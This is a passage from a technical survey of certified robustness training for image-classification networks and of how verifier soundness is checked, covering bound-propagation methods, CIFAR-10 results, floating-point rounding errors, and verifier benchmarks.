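| CROWN-IBP bounds throughout | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Parallel lines, as in Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where intervals reached 29.0% and parallel lines 22.8%. The one exception among the smaller networks was on images of clothing, where CROWN-IBP bounds did slightly better than intervals.

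If one bound is always at least as tight as another, then at the looser bound's best weights it certifies every input that the looser bound does. The tighter bound's own best weights must therefore do at least as well. hBox is provably tighter than intervals but still trained a worse network, so gradient descent must be failing to find the good weights.

Jovanović and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that the loss can jump as the weights change. For example, a network with one input x between −1 and 1 might output ReLU(x + w) + 1, where w is trainable. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is always 1. CROWN uses the lower line with slope 0 when w is negative and the line with slope 1 when w is positive, so its lower bound is 1 just below w = 0 and about 0 just above it. The gradient just below w = 0 is zero, so it does not reflect the drop. hBox jumps where a neuron changes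 from unstable to always on. The interval and parallel-line relaxations have no such jumps.

The second cause is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound is as a function of a small shift in the first layer's weights. The interval bound is piecewise linear in this shift. In a linear relaxation, the upper line of an unstable ReLU has slope u/(u − l), and in deeper layers u and l themselves contain such ratios from earlier layers. The final bound is then a ratio of polynomials, whose degree can reach 60,000 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. This degree is an upper limit, so the actual loss may be simpler. In plots of actual networks, gradient ascent on the parallel-line bound got stuck at a poor local maximum, while gradient ascent on the interval bound reached a better solution.

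The table is weak evidence for these causes, since the five methods differ in many ways. A controlled experiment supports the first cause more directly. It widened every interval by up to 2 before each ReLU, either by a constant amount or by an amount that jumps as the interval moves. The versions with jumps are strictly tighter. Constant widening gave a verified accuracy of 73.4%. The version with the fewest jumps gave 78.3%, so its extra tightness outweighed its slight discontinuity. The version with the most jumps gave 11.3%, about what a network scores by giving the same answer for every digit.

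Attempts to repair the tighter bounds usually fixed one property but worsened another, and training with the repaired bounds never produced better networks than training with interval bounds. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) keeps the bounds unchanged and smooths the training loss.

Careful tuning can also recover some of the benefit of a tighter bound. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched automatically over learning rates, schedules and other training settings. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP reached a verified accuracy of 60.9%, five points above equally tuned IBP, and the best settings gave the tighter bound substantial weight until the end of training. At 8/255 that weight had to fall almost to zero. The paradox therefore describes what current optimisers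 achieve at larger radii, and need not hold at every radius.

### Mixing attacks and bounds

Interval bounds overestimate the worst-case loss and attacks underestimate it, so later methods train on an estimate between the two. This estimate is not guaranteed to be an upper bound, so a branch-and-bound verifier checks robustness after training.

SABR, by Müller and colleagues (2023), first runs an attack and then propagates intervals over a small box around the point it finds, moving the box if necessary to keep it inside the original ball. MTL-IBP, by De Palma and colleagues (2024), takes a weighted average of the two losses:

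(1 − α) · loss at the attacked input + α · loss from interval bounds,

where α is a fixed weight between 0 and 1, not the slope of a ReLU's lower line.

In network A, an attack that finds the true worst input, (0.5, −1), gives a margin of 0.2 and a loss of 0.598. The interval loss is 0.854. SABR with a box of radius 0.1 moves the centre to (0.5, −0.9), which gives an interval bound of 0.1 over the box and a loss of 0.644. MTL-IBP with α = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.624. The SABR and MTL-IBP losses are just above the true worst-case loss here, but they can fall below it when the attack misses the worst input.

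The weight on the interval loss is often very small. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, varied it from 0.05 to 0.0005 in a related method on TinyImageNet. Standard accuracy and accuracy under attack rose as the weight fell. Verified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the weight was too small to keep the network easy to verify.

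The newest methods add a teacher, a network of the same design trained on attacked images. CC-Dist, by De Palma, trains the certified network's last hidden layer to produce outputs closer to those of the teacher's. Over six runs at 2/255, this raised standard accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and verified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP with one that trains the network to give attacked images the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the originals.

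### Results on CIFAR-10 and the price in accuracy

Each cell in the table below gives standard accuracy, followed by verified accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations. Kaulen and colleagues list two settings for each of the four methods they tuned, and the table shows the one with the higher verified accuracy. All the networks except SortNet use the same seven-layer ReLU design.

| Training method | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 | Source of the figures |
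|---|---|---|---|
| On attacked images | 88.7% / about 0% | 78.7% / about 0% | Mao and colleagues |
| IBP | 69.2% / 56.0% | 51.0% / 35.4% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3% / 60.9% | 52.5% / 34.4% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| SABR | 80.2% / 64.4% | 54.9% / 35.0% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.2% / 35.3% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CC-Dist, mean of six runs | 81.6% / 64.4% | 55.2% / 35.1% | De Palma |
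| AD-CERT | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% | Melis and colleagues |
| SortNet | 67.7% / 56.9% | 54.8% / 40.4% | Melis and colleagues |

With ordinary training, the same seven-layer network classifies 91.3% of unperturbed images correctly. At 2/255, this accuracy is 12 percentage points lower with AD-CERT and 10 points lower with CC-Dist. At 8/255, it is 36 to 38 points lower, so the networks misclassify almost half of unperturbed images.

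Better verifiers would recover little of this lost accuracy. Attacks on the AD-CERT networks fail on 68.4% of images at 2/255 and 36.7% at 8/255, so a perfect verifier could add at most 3.3 and 0.9 points to verified accuracy. Most of the drop now comes from how training changes the network. At 8/255, the drop is also mainly in standard accuracy. The network in the table that was trained on attacked images withstands attacks on 35.9% of images, hardly more than the share verified for AD-CERT, but it classifies 78.7% of unperturbed images correctly.

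The looseness of interval bounds does not by itself explain the accuracy lost in certified training. Jovanović and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Baader and colleagues that networks certifiable with intervals can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The proof does not establish how large such a network must be or how to train it.

Progress has depended heavily on the radius. At 2/255, verified accuracy rose nine points from tuned IBP to AD-CERT. At 8/255, the difference is half a point, about the largest standard deviation Kaulen and colleagues saw between training runs of the same method. SortNet, which replaces the usual layers with ones that cannot increase the ℓ∞ distance between two inputs, does much better at 8/255. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation at this radius.

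Differences in tuning can also produce small leads. On TinyImageNet at radius 1/255, AD-CERT had the highest verified accuracy in its own paper's comparison, with 28.2% against 27.7% for MTL-IBP. In the same month, Kaulen and colleagues reported 30.7% for MTL-IBP with better settings.

All the published figures are probably somewhat too high, because researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they instead held out a fifth of the training images to choose settings, the trade-offs between standard and verified accuracy on the test set were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always at 8/255. Some of that drop may come from having fewer training images.

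## Checking that a certificate is sound

Programs compute verified accuracies, and a program can have bugs even when the mathematics behind it is correct. If a bug makes the bound too low, the program certifies fewer predictions than it should, and someone usually notices. A bound that is too high makes the results look better than they should, so nobody has much reason to look for the bug.

### A checking procedure

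The checks below start with the inner problem and work outwards.

1. Check that the program has not swapped the norm and its dual. For w = (3, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the function must fall by 0.45 under ℓ∞ and by 0.3 under ℓ1. A swap exchanges these numbers. The symptom is ℓ∞ certificates at radii where attacks succeed, along with unusually weak ℓ1 certificates. An ℓ2 test can't find this error because ℓ2 is its own dual.
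2. Check that the radius and the input use the same units. If the network normalises its inputs, divide the radius by each channel's standard deviation. The symptom of forgetting this is a verified accuracy above the accuracy under an attack on the original pixels.
3. Evaluate the linear bound at the minimiser x* that the program returns. Confirm that x* lies in the perturbation set, compute wᵀx* + c directly and compare it with the formula. If the formula gives a higher value, the certificates are invalid. If it gives a lower one, the minimiser is wrong or the bound is needlessly loose. This check would expose the misprinted GCP-CROWN formula.
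4. Run the network at the centre, at x*, at random points and at the points that attacks find. No margin may lie below the certified bound. A margin that does lie below it proves that there is an error, even if both numbers are positive.
5. Confirm that every α was between 0 and 1 and every β was at least 0 when the program computed the bound it reported. The symptom of a missing clip is a bound that keeps rising during tuning until it passes a margin found by an attack.
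6. Check that the program requires a positive bound for every rival class and every case of a split. Then change the order of the rivals and run it again. If the verdict changes, the program combines the results wrongly.

The normalisation error in step 2 can change whether an input is certified. Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1, the radius is 8/255 ≈ 0.031, and the network divides each channel by a standard deviation of 0.25. The radius in normalised units is then about 0.125. If the verifier uses 0.031 instead, it covers pixel changes of only 2/255, a quarter of the stated radius. If the linear bound is 1 at the centre and ‖w‖₁ is 10 in normalised units, the correct minimum is about −0.25, but the verifier computes 0.69. Dividing by the standard deviation twice gives a radius of 0.5, which keeps certificates sound but means the verifier certifies few inputs.

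Subtracting the mean moves the centre and leaves the radius unchanged. If the channels have different standard deviations, the verifier must use the formula for stretched balls, with one radius per channel. Making normalisation the first layer of the network is simpler. This layer is linear, so bound propagation handles it exactly, and the radius stays in pixel units. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists mismatched preprocessing among the ordinary bugs that leave a certificate valid but make it apply to the wrong computation.

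Step 4 is a weak test if it uses only random points, because they rarely come close to the worst case. Setting ε to zero gives a stricter test. Every pre-activation interval then shrinks to a point and no neuron is unstable, so the bound must equal the margin at the input. A missing bias or constant term shows up as a difference between the two.

Comparing the hidden neurons' pre-activation values with their bounds also helps, because the error begins at the first layer with a value outside its interval. According to Ladner and colleagues, the University of New South Wales verifier ACT checks sampled runs against its bounds in this way.

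### Rounding in the verifier and the network

The dual-norm formula is exact in real arithmetic, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits, and round after every operation. In single precision, a common format for neural networks, one rounding changes a number by at most about one part in 2²⁴, or 6 × 10⁻⁸ of its size. For a sum of n products, the total error is at most about n/2²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever the order of addition. With 3,072 coordinates, n/2²⁴ is about 0.00018. If the absolute values add up to 10, the result can be wrong by up to about 0.0018, so a computed bound of 0.001 doesn't show that the exact value is positive. Actual errors are usually much smaller because the individual rounding errors partly cancel.

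The order of addition also affects the result. Evaluated from left to right in single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. In double precision, both give 1. A deployed network may use a different precision from the verifier, and parallel hardware may add the terms in a different order on each run. The deployed network can therefore compute a slightly different function from the one the verifier analyses.

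Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this difference can invalidate certificates. They tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses a mixed-integer solver, with 64 images and five implementations of the same convolutions. They adjusted each image's brightness until the verifier only just certified the prediction. In 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation, they found an input inside the certified ball that changed the prediction. The Winograd algorithm, which computes convolutions faster but with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

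CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the adjusted versions. Because its bounds are loose, the predictions it certifies usually have some margin to spare. But loose bounds don't guarantee soundness, and Jia and Rinard also constructed networks for which CROWN issued false certificates. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports violations within the certified radius even for unaltered test images.

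Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network in exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as deployed. They prove that the first does not imply the second. They also tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, on networks designed to behave differently depending on the precision or order of addition, and found that none was practically sound. This matters to anyone who uses a verifier to vet a network from an untrusted source, but it doesn't show that certificates for ordinary networks often fail.

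### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to add a safety margin, either by requiring the bound to exceed a small threshold or by checking a slightly larger radius than the one reported. This takes almost no extra computation and loses only the certificates that were close to failing. But Jia and Rinard warn that a fixed margin does not guarantee soundness, partly because rescaling a network can make its scores, and their rounding errors, arbitrarily large.

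A threshold calculated from the network's weights is safer. Applying the worst-case formula for sums layer by layer gives a threshold that covers every order of addition at a given precision. This threshold can become very large in deep networks, and it doesn't cover algorithms such as Winograd, which rearrange the products as well as the sums.

With outward rounding, the program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, including the bounds for hidden neurons. This takes extra arithmetic and makes the bounds slightly looser. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic with outward rounding always encloses the exact result in real arithmetic. The interval can still miss the deployed network's result if that network adds the terms in a different order, and sorting the terms by size does not fix this. If the deployment always uses the same order, precision and rounding,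 a verifier that follows them exactly is practically sound. Its certificate applies only to that deployment, and Jia and Rinard call for such requirements to be stated explicitly.

Exact solvers that use rational numbers avoid rounding in the verifier, but Jia and Rinard expect them to be too slow. The results would also hold only for a network that runs in exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep-learning library that offered it.

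Quantisation changes the network instead. If all activations are multiples of s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of s₀s₁. If the numerical error is less than half this spacing, rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error completely. The drawback is that developers have to train a quantised network, and Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied robust training for such networks much less.

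Besides making rounding errors, a verifier can return NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0/0). Jia and Rinard mention that MIPVerify has done so on pruned networks. Every ordinary test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than a number is false, so a program that certifies unless b ≤ 0 would certify the prediction if b is NaN. It should certify only if b > 0.

### Tests with known answers

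The organisers of the annual competition usually don't know the correct answers in advance. If tools give different answers, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. A tool therefore generally receives the 150-point penalty for a false certificate only if another tool finds a counterexample.

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the specification by up to a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. In 2026, the input had to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers reran the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output satisfied the conditions for a counterexample only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool received full points, but the result did not count against tools that had certified the prediction.

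*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, May 2026) presents a test that doesn't depend on agreement between verifiers. It uses networks whose robustness follows from a short argument that relaxations tend not to capture. One family has pairs of ReLU neurons with inputs z and 2γ − z, where γ is positive. The larger input in each pair is always at least γ, so at least one neuron is on, but a relaxation that treats the neurons separately allows both outputs to be zero. The network takes the larger output from each pair, and the smallest of these is the correct class's score. All rival scores are zero, so the margin is at least γ for every input.

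The full test had 225 instances from nine such constructions, all labelled robust. Five verifiers ran on a 32-core processor with a limit of 600 seconds per instance.

| Verifier | Robust (correct) | Not robust (wrong) | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
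| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the wrong answers to numerical tolerances. Some occurred when they set the radius to 0.999 times the exact robust radius.

Some labels are more reliable than others. For 22 polynomial networks, they depend on a numerical search for a point in the box where the margin is zero. The search used 50 random starts, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Another 31 depend on a mixed-integer solver, and such solvers usually work in floating point themselves. The other 172 follow from analytical arguments.

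Since every instance is meant to be robust, the table can't reveal false certificates. A program that always answered "robust" would get a perfect score. A separate test with non-robust instances uncovered a false certificate from a popular verifier, which the paper does not name. One of the verifier's routines checked several possible violations in turn, such as different rival classes winning, but apparently returned only the last result. If an earlier violation was possible and the last was not, the verifier could report the prediction as robust. Changing the order of the checks would have exposed this bug, which the developers have since fixed.

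SoundnessBench tests for the same kind of error on a larger scale, using instances with planted counterexamples, for which "robust" is the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues used it to find bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The α,β-CROWN team proposed a version for the 2025 competition, and Kaulen and colleagues note that any claim of robustness on that version would probably indicate a bug.

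Another check is to compare the outputs of independent implementations. Given the same network, perturbation set, slopes and pre-activation bounds, two correct programs must produce the same linear bound up to rounding. Luna, which LeCates and Wu published in March 2026, can be compared with auto_LiRPA in this way, although both use the Torch library, so an error in Torch could affect both. The published comparison covers speed and the width of the bounds, but a narrower bound is not evidence of soundness, because an unsound bound can also be narrower.

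Luna has more than 45 test files. Some check that CROWN's bounds are at least as tight as interval bounds, but a correct program can fail this test, as CROWN with its default slope does on network A. LeCates and Wu say that Luna's guarantees hold only up to floating-point rounding.

### What TorchLean proves

Tests can find errors but can't show that none remain. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, checks every step of a proof with a small trusted program. TorchLean defines neural networks within Lean, so running a network and bounding it both use the same mathematical object. Usually, a developer exports the network to a file for the verifier, and the exported version may differ from the original.

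George and colleagues prove that backpropagation computes the correct derivative of any supported network if each operation's derivative rule is correct. They also say they have proved that interval propagation is sound, which matters more here because a certificate's soundness doesn't depend on gradients. They have implemented CROWN-style linear bounds, but the full α,β-CROWN optimisation is still in progress.

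TorchLean's *α-CROWN transfer step (graph dialect)* defines how to check a tuned certificate one operation at a time. The module takes the slopes as fixed inputs and does not tune them. For each operation, it recomputes the linear bounds from those of the preceding operations, so the checker can compare them with the certificate. If a required bound is missing or the dimensions don't match, it returns no result.

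The rule covers linear layers, ReLUs, sums and operations that only reshape the data. For any other operation, it uses a constant bound from the interval already computed for that operation, and the end-to-end theorems assume that this interval is correct. Proof checking therefore takes a good deal of work for each new operation, because each needs its own rule and proof.

TorchLean also includes a formal model of single-precision arithmetic, so a proof can account for rounding. The proofs still don't cover its GPU routines, which George and colleagues explicitly treat as unverified code.
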